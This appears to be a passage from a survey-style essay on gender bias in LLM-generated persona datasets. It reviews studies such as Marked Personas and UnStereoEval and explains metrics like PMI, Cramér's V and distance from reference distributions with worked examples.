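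The difference was also small. For likability, partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) was 0.739 for toxicity and 0.046 for the interaction between toxicity and the persona's gender. Jiri and Kayla also had different quotes, so some of that 0.046 may reflect what they said rather than their gender. The experiment is strong evidence that people dislike toxic personas, but weak evidence about whether the persona's gender affects how much.

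### Stereotypes made of compliments

Negative screening can reduce only those gender stereotypes that are unfavourable, and many aren't. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long since superseded, to describe imaginary people from 15 groups, which combined five races or ethnicities with three genders (man, woman and non-binary person). Each model generated 90 descriptions per group, for a total of 2,700.

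The researchers then looked for words that set a group apart from a default group, using white people and men as the defaults. They compared each word's odds of appearing in the two sets of personas and kept the word if the difference was statistically significant. The list for women included "delicate", "petite", "beauty", "grace" and "modest", while the list for men included "muscular", "broad" and "sports".

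They also ran the personas through VADER, a program that scores sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) using a dictionary of rated words. GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. The distinguishing words averaged 0.05, close to neutral, and none was negative.

A sentiment screen would pass almost all of this text because it scores one persona at a time, while a stereotype is a difference between groups. Suppose that "delicate" appears in 30 of 100 personas of women and 2 of 100 personas of men. The association between the trait and gender is

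P(delicate | woman) − P(delicate | man) = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

If every persona scores above the threshold, the screen removes nobody and the difference stays at 0.28. A stricter threshold would remove the least cheerful personas, which doesn't help because "delicate" isn't a gloomy word.

GPT-4's personas resemble what a thorough screen for negative traits would leave. Cheng and colleagues used an existing list of stereotypes about Black Americans to compare them with descriptions that people had written from the same prompt. Listed words such as "lazy", "violent" and "criminal" never appeared in the models' personas. "Tall" and "athletic" did appear, and by this measure GPT-4's personas were more stereotyped than the human descriptions. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias had removed the negative words but left the positive ones. They could not check this because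 the company had not published its methods.

Even a compliment that contradicts a stereotype can single out a group. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, presumably because the model treated independence as a default for men and left it unstated. "Resilience" appeared mainly in portrayals of Black women and other women of color. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress, so they consider the word harmful in this pattern, though it sounds positive. The objection to the pattern depends only on how unevenly the models use the word, so it applies even if some readers find that judgment too strict because people do describe themselves as resilient.

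### Do dark traits make a persona more gendered?

Unfavourable traits could still matter if they lead a model to write about men and women in more stereotyped ways. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23,400 short texts. They summarise their results as showing that "dark" personality traits strengthened gender stereotypes and prosocial traits weakened them. This would be an argument for screening out negatively described characters, but the detailed results are less clear-cut.

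Six models were prompted to write as a man or a woman in India with a particular job and personality. Each text was something the job requires, such as a nurse's patient care report or a taxi driver's ride summary. Half of the 50 jobs were stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. The personalities came from two psychological frameworks. The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (manipulating others), narcissism and psychopathy. HEXACO has six broader traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each trait had a high and a low version, which made 18 personalities. The models wrote all the texts in English and in Hindi, along with 150 texts per language for which the prompt gave no personality.

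To score a text, the researchers used a program that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the vectors of about 1,000 short sentences built from stereotypically male words, and did the same with about 1,100 for stereotypically female words. The score of a sentence *s* is

bias(*s*) = cos(*s*, male average) − cos(*s*, female average),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means that the sentence is closer to the male words. The score of a whole text is that of its most extreme sentence.

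Adding a personality raised the share of male-leaning texts for every model in both languages:

| Model | English, without → with personality | Hindi, without → with personality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 57% → 65% | 77% → 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% → 69% | 60% → 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% → 63% | 59% → 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55% → 56% | 62% → 64% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 33% → 54% | 54% → 56% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 39% → 51% | 46% → 59% |

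The increases range from 0.4 to 21 percentage points. A share based on 150 texts has a standard error of about 4 points, so several of the smaller increases could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all twelve shares rose by chance. The score itself changed only slightly. For Llama in English, the median rose from 0.018 to 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1.

These figures combine all the personalities, including the pleasant ones. When Kumar and colleagues separated the traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy moved texts towards the male words, and narcissism did so less strongly. But agreeableness, honesty-humility and conscientiousness moved them in the same direction by a similar amount. Only openness and emotionality moved them towards the female words, and extraversion had no clear effect. The results for agreeableness and honesty-humility contradict both the paper's own summary that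 prosocial traits weaken stereotypes and the thesis version, *The Persona Effect*, in which Kumar and Gautam report that these two traits reduced the bias.

Honesty-humility and Machiavellianism may have had similar results because the main analysis gives a single effect per trait, although every trait had a high and a low version. The low version of honesty-humility describes someone who flatters people and ignores rules for personal gain, and the low version of Machiavellianism describes someone open and honest. If the analysis pooled the two versions, both traits would mix schemers with honest people.

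The score has two further problems as a measure of stereotyping. First, it measures how masculine a text sounds, not whether the text stereotypes its character. A ruthless woman who scores as more male fits the stereotype of women less closely. The claim that dark traits strengthen stereotypes therefore fits the male personas better than the female ones, and the shifts were also larger for the male personas. Second, a manipulative character may well score as masculine partly because the researchers' list of male words includes "deceive", "cheat", "bribe" and "bully", although the female list also has some unpleasant words, such as "steal" and "gossip".

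Human judgements avoid both problems, though the study has few. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of texts, one with a personality and one without, about characters with the same job and gender. By majority vote, the text with the personality was more stereotyped in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. The paper doesn't break this result down by trait, so the result suggests that personality descriptions in general bring out stereotypes but doesn't show whether dark traits do so more than others.

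The texts show differences between male and female personas that the score can't capture. Given high psychopathy, Llama's female domestic worker planned to shrink her employer's clothes and put enough spice in the dinner to cause a stomachache. The male one ordered biryani at the household's expense and ate from the good china. Kumar and colleagues see in this a stereotype of women as covertly aggressive and men as openly defiant. Both examples also confirm that a model will act out an antisocial persona, so screening out such personas would probably make the output less nasty. But male and female personas also differed when given high emotionality, which isn't a moral failing and so gives no reason to screen them out. Gemma's male engineer boasted of his genius and named his design "The Iron Phoenix", while the female engineer worried about accidents.

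### Traits pushed to extremes

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality but no gender, and recorded which gender the models chose. The personalities came from 826 questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in while simulating a group of people who were 79% female. Five models received the answers and invented a person to match, including age, gender, sexual orientation, job and politics. The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and repeated the exercise.

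| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 5% | 45% → 6% | 29% → 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% → 1% | 9% → 3% | 3% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% → 5% | 78% → 94% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% → 89% | 9% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

A set of unfavourable answers changed the gender of most of the population. GPT-4o and Claude made nearly all of these characters non-binary, and also gay, bisexual or otherwise LGBTQ+, while Llama 3.1 70B made them men. Psychological research offers some support for higher psychoticism scores among men, but Amidei and colleagues know of none that links psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a disorder. That may be part of the explanation, but the same characters also became overwhelmingly progressive and more often had creative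 jobs, so the models may have been portraying rebels or artists rather than dangerous people.

Maximising neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, had milder effects. The share of women rose from 88% to 98% in Claude's personas and from 22% to 30% in Llama 3.1 70B's. The direction matches human data, in which women score higher on neuroticism on average.

These results are the best evidence that negative screening can affect gender bias, because dropping the antisocial characters would remove the association between antisocial traits and non-binary people. But it would also remove many of the non-binary characters. A dataset with 1,000 of Claude's ordinary personas and 1,000 with maximum psychoticism would contain about 999 non-binary characters, 32 from the ordinary half and 967 from the other. A screen that removed every antisocial persona would delete 97% of them, leaving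 about 32 among the remaining 1,000 personas.

### What screening costs

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever unfavourable descriptions are unevenly distributed. If a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the men and 10 of the women are criminals, removing the criminals leaves 450 men and 490 women. Anyone who screens a balanced dataset should therefore recount the genders afterwards.

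Screening also narrows the range of people in a dataset. A dataset without forgers, liars or debtors is a poor basis for simulating a population, because real survey respondents include all three. Screening also leaves gaps in safety training, because harmless characters have fewer plausible reasons to make requests that the model should refuse.

People who use personas at work are divided about this trade-off. *Intentionally Biasing User Representation?* (Qatar Computing Research Institute, 2022) describes a system that builds personas from social media and lets the user switch toxic quotes on or off. Among 50 publishing professionals, some wanted the filter, some objected to it and others were in between. Their views depended mostly on the kind of story they were working on; a journalist writing about online hate, for example, needs to see the hateful quotes. The researchers recommend leaving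 the choice to the user and warn that removing the quotes can misrepresent the audience.

Automatic filters can remove a disproportionate share of text by or about minorities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of web pages that excludes any page containing a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. This filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay, lesbian or bisexual people were also especially likely to be removed, although many of them were neither offensive nor sexual. A filter on a persona dataset would make the same mistake if it deleted a gay office cleaner along with the characters who insult him.

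The loss from filtering carries over to the model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to reduce toxicity in GPT-2, including further training on filtered text. The models' predictions worsened more for African American English and text that mentions minorities than for white-aligned English. The researchers traced this to toxicity datasets that too often label harmless mentions of minorities as toxic.

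Removing hostile text may not be the best way to get a polite model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small OLMo models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The models trained on some 4chan text were more toxic at first, but they represented toxicity more distinctly internally. This made them easier to steer away from it as they generated text, and after steering they were less toxic than models trained on clean text alone. The result weakens the assumption that a model behaves best when trained on no examples of bad behaviour. However, the experiment concerned general pretraining and abusive language, so it doesn't show that including characters such as forgers improves a persona dataset.

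Dataset makers can avoid many of the drawbacks of deleting characters by labelling them instead. If wrongful roles, bad traits, hardships and insults each had a separate label, a team that hires role-players could leave out the forgers and keep the people in debt. A team that trains a model to refuse fraud could do the opposite.

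## Measuring gender bias in persona text

ComperDial reports no before-and-after figures for its cleaning, but anyone who cleans a persona dataset can calculate them. The six measures below apply to the data itself, while tests such as CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias and HONEST apply to a trained model.

The example throughout is an invented dataset of 100 police personas (90 men and 10 women) and 100 nurse personas (90 women and 10 men). Every persona's name shows their gender, but only the police have gendered titles, "policeman" and "policewoman". An editor first changes these titles to "police officer". Later, the editor assigns new names at random so that each job has 50 men and 50 women.

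### Share of personas with a gender marker

The simplest measure is a count:

marker share = personas with at least one gender marker / all personas.

Every police persona has a gendered title and no nurse persona does, so the share of personas with a gender marker is 100/200, or 50%. Names don't count, because they are proxies for gender rather than markers of it. The count is a good way to check a rewriting program, since it will include any "policewoman" the program missed.

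But a low count doesn't mean the text is free of gender. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* had OLMo 3 write stories about people whose gender was stated in the prompt. The model wrote 15.9% of these stories in the first person without a gendered pronoun, so the researchers decided against counting pronouns.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

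PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*))].

A PMI of 0 means independence. In the example, half of the personas are police officers, half are men, and 45% are both. The PMI of police work and men is log₂(0.45 / 0.25) = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85. For police work and women, it is log₂(0.05 / 0.25), or about −2.3.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract one PMI from the other, which leaves a simple ratio:

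PMI(word, women) − PMI(word, men) = log [P(word | women) / P(word | men)].

In English Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near words such as "she" and "daughter" as near words such as "he" and "son". Across occupations, this measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of American workers who are women. Methods based on word vectors did about as well (0.71), but their results are harder to trace back to particular passages.

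A rare word's ratio can easily be due to chance. If karate appears in 6 of 100 personas of men and 2 of 100 personas of women, the ratio is 3. For rare words, Valentini and colleagues approximate the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio as √(1/*f*₁ + 1/*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two counts. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.6 to 15, so the data are compatible with no association. In a dataset ten times the size, with counts of 60 and 20, the interval is 1.8 to 5.0.

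PMI also treats "cop" and "police officer" as unrelated words unless the researcher groups them. More importantly, the result depends on what the researcher counts as a sign of gender. If only titles and pronouns count, the association seems to disappear after neutral rewriting because there is nothing left to measure, but the PMI between police work and men is still 0.85 when names count.

### Cramér's V

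PMI describes one pair, such as police work and men. Cramér's V summarises a whole table of jobs and genders in a number from 0 (independence) to 1 (the strongest possible association):

V = √[χ² / (*n* · min(*r* − 1, *k* − 1))].

Here *n* is the number of personas, *r* the number of genders and *k* the number of jobs. To get χ², one takes (observed − expected)² / expected for each cell of the table and adds up the results. If job and gender were independent, each of the four cells in the example would hold 50 personas. They hold 90 or 10, which is 40 too many or too few, so

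χ² = 4 · 40² / 50 = 128 and V = √(128 / 200) = 0.8.

V does not show which gender is associated with which job, so a dataset with 90 policewomen and 90 male nurses would also score 0.8. It also does not measure overall imbalance. With 90 men in each job, V would be 0 even though 180 of the 200 personas were men. Chance alone can raise V. If the editor tossed a coin for each persona's gender instead of fixing equal numbers, V would average about 0.06 rather than 0.

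### Gender predictability

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then guesses the label of new ones. Its success at guessing gender from persona text gives another measure:

gender predictability = accuracy − share of the commoner gender.

The example has 100 men and 100 women, so always guessing the same gender is right half the time. A classifier given only the job can label police as men and nurses as women, which is right for 90% of the personas, 40 percentage points better. If it is also given the names, it reaches 100% both before and after the editor's reassignment. A test of how much the jobs and context reveal about gender should therefore leave out the names.

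A classifier can combine many weak clues to gender, such as a hobby, a trait and a family role. But low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is poor, and high accuracy doesn't show which words revealed the gender. A language model used as the classifier may also guess from the stereotype of the job. The classifier in OLMo 3 was told to go by cues such as names, titles and pronouns. It matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories, picked the other gender in 5.5% and found none in 4.0%. Errors at this rate matter when the differences being measured are only a few percentage points.

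### Difference in sentiment

This measure compares the average sentiment scores of the women's and the men's personas:

sentiment difference = mean score for women − mean score for men.

The OLMo 3 study used a classifier to label each sentence +1 or −1, then averaged the labels over the story. The classifier had no neutral option, so even "I work nights" would have to count as positive or negative.

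A difference between the average scores of men and women can come entirely from their jobs. Suppose that police personas average 0.6 and nurse personas 0.8, whatever the person's gender, and that 90% of the men are police and 10% are nurses, while the women are split the other way. The men then average 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.62 and the women 0.78. The difference is 0.16, although men and women in the same job have the same average. It is better to compare men and women who have the same job.

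Sentiment also differs from regard, which is how favourably a text presents a person's place in society. "She happily fetches coffee for the brilliant men on her team" is cheerful but puts the woman in a subordinate role.

Negative screening can automatically shrink the sentiment difference between men and women. If a screen removes every persona that scores below 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, all remaining scores are between 0.8 and 1. The average for men and the average for women therefore can't differ by more than 0.2, whatever traits the personas have.

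### Distance from a reference distribution

The last measure compares the make-up of the dataset with a reference distribution. A common choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TVD = ½ · Σ |share in the data − share in the reference|.

The four groups in the example (male police, female police, male nurses, female nurses) make up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the dataset. If the reference is 25% in each group, the distance is 0.40. The reference could instead be an imaginary country where the two jobs are equally common, 80% of police officers are men and 90% of nurses are women. The reference shares are then 40%, 10%, 5% and 45%, and the distance is only 0.05.

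### What the two edits change

| Measure | Original | Neutral titles | Neutral titles and random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a gendered title | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| PMI of police work and men | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Cramér's V | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gender predictability from the job | 40 points | 40 points | 0 points |
| Sentiment difference | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Distance from an equal split | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
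| Distance from the imaginary country | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Neutral titles change only the first row. A measure that counts only the replaced words will always show success, because replacing them lowers the count. A fair test of neutral rewriting needs at least one measure that the rewriting doesn't automatically change, such as V with gender taken from the names or from the maker's records. ComperDial's hidden gender field would have been suitable for this.

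Using random names reduces the value in every row to zero except the last, where the distance rises from 0.05 to 0.35. This edit removes the association between job and gender but makes the dataset less like the imaginary country, so choosing a measure means taking a view on what the personas are for.

### Cramér's V in the Persona Brainstorm Audit

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) adapted V to compare the personas that different language models invent. For their Persona Brainstorm Audit, they asked 12 models for 20 diverse profiles at a time and collected 10,000 from each model. Each profile had a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They then calculated V for 16 pairs of attributes, such as gender and occupation.

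Cao and colleagues first had to solve two problems. One was that the models used very different labels. GPT-5 mini produced 1,977 distinct occupations, while the small model Ministral-3B produced only 115. They had GPT-5 merge the labels and people check the result, which left 18 occupations and three genders. Merging makes the models comparable but can hide an association. If police officers and nurses both became "public service workers", the example dataset would have 100 men and 100 women in a single job, and the association of 0.8 would disappear. The audit keeps the original labels so that researchers can examine the jobs within a category. Within healthcare, for instance, at least 85% of every model's nurses were women.

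The same V also indicates different strengths of association in tables of different sizes. By a common convention, an association is large when V reaches 0.5/√*d*, where *d* is the smaller of *r* − 1 and *k* − 1. If there are at least as many jobs as genders, this threshold is 0.5 for two genders, 0.35 for three and 0.29 for four. Cao and colleagues rescaled V against thresholds of this kind. On their scale, values up to 0.33 are small, up to 0.66 medium, up to 1 high, and above 1 very high. The police and nurse dataset would be very high, since its V of 0.8 is well above the threshold of 0.5.

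The method is fairly stable. The severity label for gender and occupation stayed the same when the researchers varied the sample from 5,000 to 20,000 personas for six of the models. But the audit has no reference distribution and treats every association as bias. A model whose personas matched the actual workforce would get a poor score, because jobs are far from evenly split between men and women.

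### The Korean personas and the choice of reference

Two studies of Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's collection of one million Korean personas, use official statistics as the standard instead. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, divided the V in the dataset by the V in the official figures and flagged any ratio below 0.7. For gender and occupation, V was 0.209 in the dataset and 0.362 in the Korean workforce, a ratio of 0.58. Women made up 29% of plant and machine operators in the dataset but under 10% in the workforce, and 40% of managers compared with 19%. They were underrepresented among clerks, at 41% compared with 53%.

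The Persona Brainstorm Audit would count a V of 0.209 against these personas because it is above zero, whereas the problem here is that it is lower than the population's. Bae calls the gap a matter of fidelity rather than fairness, since V can't distinguish a deliberate attempt to avoid stereotypes from a failure to reproduce the population.

Even with the reference fixed, the result depended on how Bae sorted the dataset's 2,120 job descriptions into nine official classes. An automatic rule gave the ratio of 0.58, which failed. After Bae reviewed 757 of the descriptions by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just enough to pass. The association was weaker than in the workforce under both sortings.

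Bae's figures also show that V can be close to the official value even when the dataset has errors in opposite directions. For gender, age and labour force participation, V was 0.42 in the dataset and 0.39 in the official figures. But the participation rate was 16 percentage points too high for men under 30, partly because of a difference in definitions, and about 13 points too low for people aged 60 and over.

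Bae ran the same calculation on Persona Hub and got a V of 0.208, compared with 0.594 in American statistics. That result is much weaker evidence because only 1,591 of the first million personas had both an identifiable gender and an occupation he could match, and these covered four occupations.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tested how much the assessment of the Korean personas depends on which official statistics they are compared with. NVIDIA names the Korean statistics service as a source but doesn't specify which table or date it used, so Song and Hong compared the dataset with several official distributions of adults across 204 groups defined by gender, age group and province. They did not compare occupations.

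| Reference | Distance in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| Census 2024, all residents | 1.42 |
| Census 2024, Korean nationals | 0.56 |
| Census 2025, Korean nationals | 1.39 |

No subgroup built from these 204 groups differs from the reference by more points than this distance. A distance of 1.81 points equals the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people. A distance of 0.56 points is close to the best anyone could expect, because drawing a million people at random from an official distribution already gives a distance of about 0.51.

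The dataset's apparent faults also depended on the reference population. Its share of people aged 70 and over was 1.13 percentage points too low compared with the residents of April 2026, but no age group was off by more than 0.11 points compared with those of January 2025. The gap grew because the population aged while the personas stayed the same, so it does not show that the generator underrepresents old people.

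Song and Hong could also remove the distance by weighting the personas so that all 204 groups matched their official shares. This has the same problem as the police titles, since the distance falls to zero by construction and the weighting doesn't correct anything outside the three variables. Even before weighting, the dataset's gender split was only 0.05 points off, yet Bae found women in the wrong proportions in most occupations.

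### UnStereoEval: sentences with almost no gendered words

Word measures can also test the assumption behind lexical debiasing, that bias lies in gendered words. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) presents UnStereoEval, a test in which language models choose between "he" and "she" in sentences stripped of nearly all gender associations.

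They first scored words using the Pile, a large public collection of training text. For each word *w*, they counted how often it occurred within a window of ten words with "she" and with "he", and calculated

δ(*w*) = PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he").

A sentence gets the score of its most gendered word, the one whose δ is furthest from zero. The researchers accept the sentence if that score lies within a limit, such as ±0.65. An average would be more lenient, because many neutral words could dilute the effect of one strongly gendered word.

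Only 409 of 1,586 sentence pairs from WinoBias and 107 of 240 from Winogender, two older tests about occupations and pronouns, met the limit of 0.65. Belem and colleagues therefore picked 500 nearly neutral words and had ChatGPT write sentences using each one, once with "he" and once with "she". They then made a copy of each sentence with the other pronoun and discarded pairs in which either version sounded unnatural. One pair they kept is "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here".

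A model passes a sentence pair if it gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models passed only 9% to 41% of the pairs, so each favored one gender by more than that ratio in at least 59%. Removing the pairs with more strongly gendered words made little difference, changing the pass rate by at most 1.3 percentage points on the shortest new sentences and by at most about 12 on the older tests.

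The preferred gender varied by dataset, model and sentence. On the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, all the models leaned towards "he". On the shortest new sentences, OLMo-7B leaned strongly towards "she" and Mixtral just as strongly towards "he". In the sentence about being here, 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". Most preferred "she" as the person who "plans adventurous vacations every year", according to the team's own summary on AIhub, *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024).

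Part of the preference for "he" may have an ordinary explanation. PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is, but a model's predictions don't:

P("she" | *w*) / P("he" | *w*) = [P(*w* | "she") / P(*w* | "he")] · [P("she") / P("he")].

For a perfectly neutral word, the first factor on the right is 1. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a model that has learned the text exactly will still give "he" twice the probability of "she" and fail the test. This can't explain why OLMo-7B gives "she" the higher probability. Scoring words one at a time also misses words that suggest a gender only in combination. But Belem and colleagues searched their sentences for hidden patterns and found none, and six people who checked samples judged 97% of them neutral on average. The result is therefore good evidence that removing gendered words from a text doesn't make a model neutral about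 it, though the cause is still unclear.

The 28 models are now old, and newer tests use other methods. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 to imagine who had written childlike phrases, such as one about a doll or a Superman figure. On their index, 0 means that the model always gave the stereotypical gender and 1 that it always gave the opposite. Every model scored below 0.4, so stereotypes still guided most answers, but some models stereotyped one kind of phrase more than the other. Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine phrase to a girl (0) but followed the stereotype less strictly for feminine phrases (0.25). Mistral Small 4 followed it less strictly for masculine phrases (0.39) than for feminine ones (0.16). Five models showed no significant difference between masculine and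 feminine phrases.

The same model can also look more or less biased depending on the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers five reward models, which score other models' answers during training. It reports that the one that showed the least bias on Winogender had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another test, StereoSet.

A breakdown by job makes the mismatch between OLMo 3's training data and its behaviour even clearer. The researchers looked up 15 occupations in the supervised fine-tuning texts and found that most appeared mainly with men. Yet after training on these texts, the model's odds of making a character a woman were 2.3 times as high as before.

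## Gender that context still reveals

An invented persona might read, "I am a policeman. I do karate. I grill at weekends." Neutral rewriting changes "policeman" to "police officer" and keeps the rest, which contains no gendered words. But if men are more likely than women to be police officers, do karate and grill, all three details are still proxies for gender.

### How weak clues add up

The strength of a proxy is its likelihood ratio:

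ratio = P(clue | man) / P(clue | woman).

If 20% of men and 10% of women do karate, the ratio is 2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines several independent clues by multiplication:

odds after the clues = odds before · ratio₁ · ratio₂ · ratio₃.

Suppose that men and women are equally common, so the odds that the persona is a man start at 1 to 1. Police work multiplies those odds by 4, karate by 2 and grilling by 1.5. The odds become 4 · 2 · 1.5 = 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or 92%. The job alone gives 80%, karate alone 67% and grilling alone 60%. The word "policeman" made the gender almost certain, so neutral rewriting has lowered the probability from nearly 100% to 92%.

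Simple multiplication is correct only if the clues are independent among men and among women. If they aren't, the ratio for karate has to come from police officers rather than from everybody:

P(karate | man, police) / P(karate | woman, police).

If all officers learn karate in training, this ratio is 1. Karate then gives no evidence of gender beyond what the job gives, and the odds stay at 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Dependence between clues can also make a clue stronger. If policewomen do karate less often than other women, while policemen do it as often as other men, the ratio among officers is above 2.

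The ratios also depend on the population. In a dataset that assigns genders at random, as ComperDial probably does, every clue chosen without regard to gender has a ratio of about 1. A classifier trained only on that dataset could do no better than guess. But readers may still picture a police officer as a man because of what they know about real officers, and a language model may do the same.

### Biographies after three rounds of removal

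Saran and George, in *Bias Aware AI*, measured how much gender survives in real descriptions of people. At the University at Buffalo, they worked with three collections: 728,321 short biographies from a dataset called WikiBios, 99,994 longer Wikipedia biographies, and 26,661 obituaries from *The New York Times*. The average text had 117, 458 and 762 words respectively. They removed gender in three steps, each building on the one before:

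1. They replaced titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." with "Mx."
2. They replaced gendered pronouns with "they", "them" and "their", partly using Sun and colleagues' rewriting program.
3. They replaced the subject's name with "This person", and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that "actress" became "performer" and "son" became "child".

Three kinds of model then predicted the person's gender. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and ignores word order. BERT, an older neural network, uses word order but reads at most 512 tokens, so it processed only the opening of most of the longer texts. LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, received no training for the task.

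Because most of the texts are about men, a program that always answers "man" would be right 70% to 83% of the time. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points each model scores above that program.

| Texts | Share of men | Model | After step 1 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios | 83% | Bag of words | 91.1% (+8.1) | 86.5% (+3.5) |
| WikiBios | 83% | BERT | 92.3% (+9.3) | 88.2% (+5.2) |
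| WikiBios | 83% | LLaMA-2 | 95.2% (+12.2) | 82.8% (−0.2) |
| Wikipedia biographies | 70% | Bag of words | 94.7% (+24.7) | 92.7% (+22.7) |
| Wikipedia biographies | 70% | BERT | 93.2% (+23.2) | 87.7% (+17.7) |
| Obituaries | 82% | Bag of words | 93.5% (+11.5) | 89.2% (+7.2) |
| Obituaries | 82% | BERT | 96.5% (+14.5) | 96.4% (+14.4) |
| Obituaries | 82% | LLaMA-2 | 97.9% (+15.9) | 86.5% (+4.5) |

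Two results are strong evidence that the text still reveals gender after the removal. The bag-of-words model reached 92.7% accuracy on the Wikipedia biographies, making about three quarters fewer mistakes than always guessing "man" would. BERT reached 96.4% on the obituaries, making four fifths fewer mistakes than the same guess would there.

The WikiBios results are much weaker. LLaMA-2 scored 82.8%, but always guessing "man" would score 83%. Saran and George describe LLaMA-2's score as well above chance, which would be right if the test set had equal numbers of men and women. In that case, all the other leads would be larger too. The paper doesn't give the make-up of the test sets.

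Some of the remaining accuracy came from incomplete removal rather than context. When Saran and George sorted 1,200 of LLaMA-2's explanations into groups, 21% relied on names the software missed, such as "Saldivar". Another 28% relied on stereotypes about jobs, and 12% treated the neutral "they" as a sign of a man. A model's explanation doesn't always describe the real cause of its answer, but missed names are a plausible problem in any large dataset. They may also help explain why BERT's accuracy on the obituaries hardly fell.

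The labels can also be wrong. Saran and George counted a text as male if it contained more masculine than feminine pronouns, so an obituary of a woman that dwells on her husband's career could be labelled as a man's. Because the labels came from pronoun counts, it matters when the pronouns were removed. The paper describes step 1 as removing only titles in one passage, but pronouns as well in another. The second version fits the results better, since a classifier that could still count the pronouns should have reproduced the labels almost perfectly.

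The paper also reports conflicting weights for "wife". In the text, the word is the strongest sign of a man, with a weight of +37.6, which makes sense because most people with wives are men. A table lists it as a sign of a woman, with a weight of −11.8. The text gives the same weight for "husband", so the table probably has the wrong word.

Replacing a gendered word with a neutral one may not remove the clue to gender. "Actress" had a strongly female weight of −26.3, and "performer", which replaced both "actor" and "actress", still had a weight of −6.5. Saran and George conclude that the classifier had learned to treat the new word as a stand-in for the old one. A simpler explanation is that acting may be a more common career among the women in the collection than among the men, in which case the profession would be a clue to gender whatever word is used for it. However, the result is unclear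 because the same table also gives "performer" a small male weight, and a word has only one weight in this kind of classifier.

### From "air" to "air force"

In the obituaries, the word "air" was one of the strongest signs that the subject was a man. To find out why, Saran and George looked at the ten words on either side of each use. The word occurred in 1,847 passages about men and 214 about women. Military phrases such as "air force", "air corps" and "air base" made up 64% of the uses in men's obituaries. "Air force" alone occurred 782 times for men and 11 times for women.

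That is a ratio of 71 to 1, but the collection has about 4.6 times as many obituaries of men. Correcting for this gives roughly 16 to 1, which is still a very strong clue. The correction matters more for everyday uses. "Fresh air" occurred 61 times for men and 29 times for women, which Saran and George treat as fairly balanced, but relative to the number of obituaries it was about twice as common for women. "Air" by itself therefore combines a strong male clue with a weaker female one, and after the correction it is only about 1.9 times as common for men.

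A word list can't remove these gender cues well. Deleting "air" would ruin "fresh air", and deleting "air force" would remove a fact about someone's life. The same is true of "world", which also indicated a man, mostly because of the world wars. An editor who wanted to hide the gender of Kristy, ComperDial's bodyguard, would also have to decide whether to delete her military service, which is most of her backstory.

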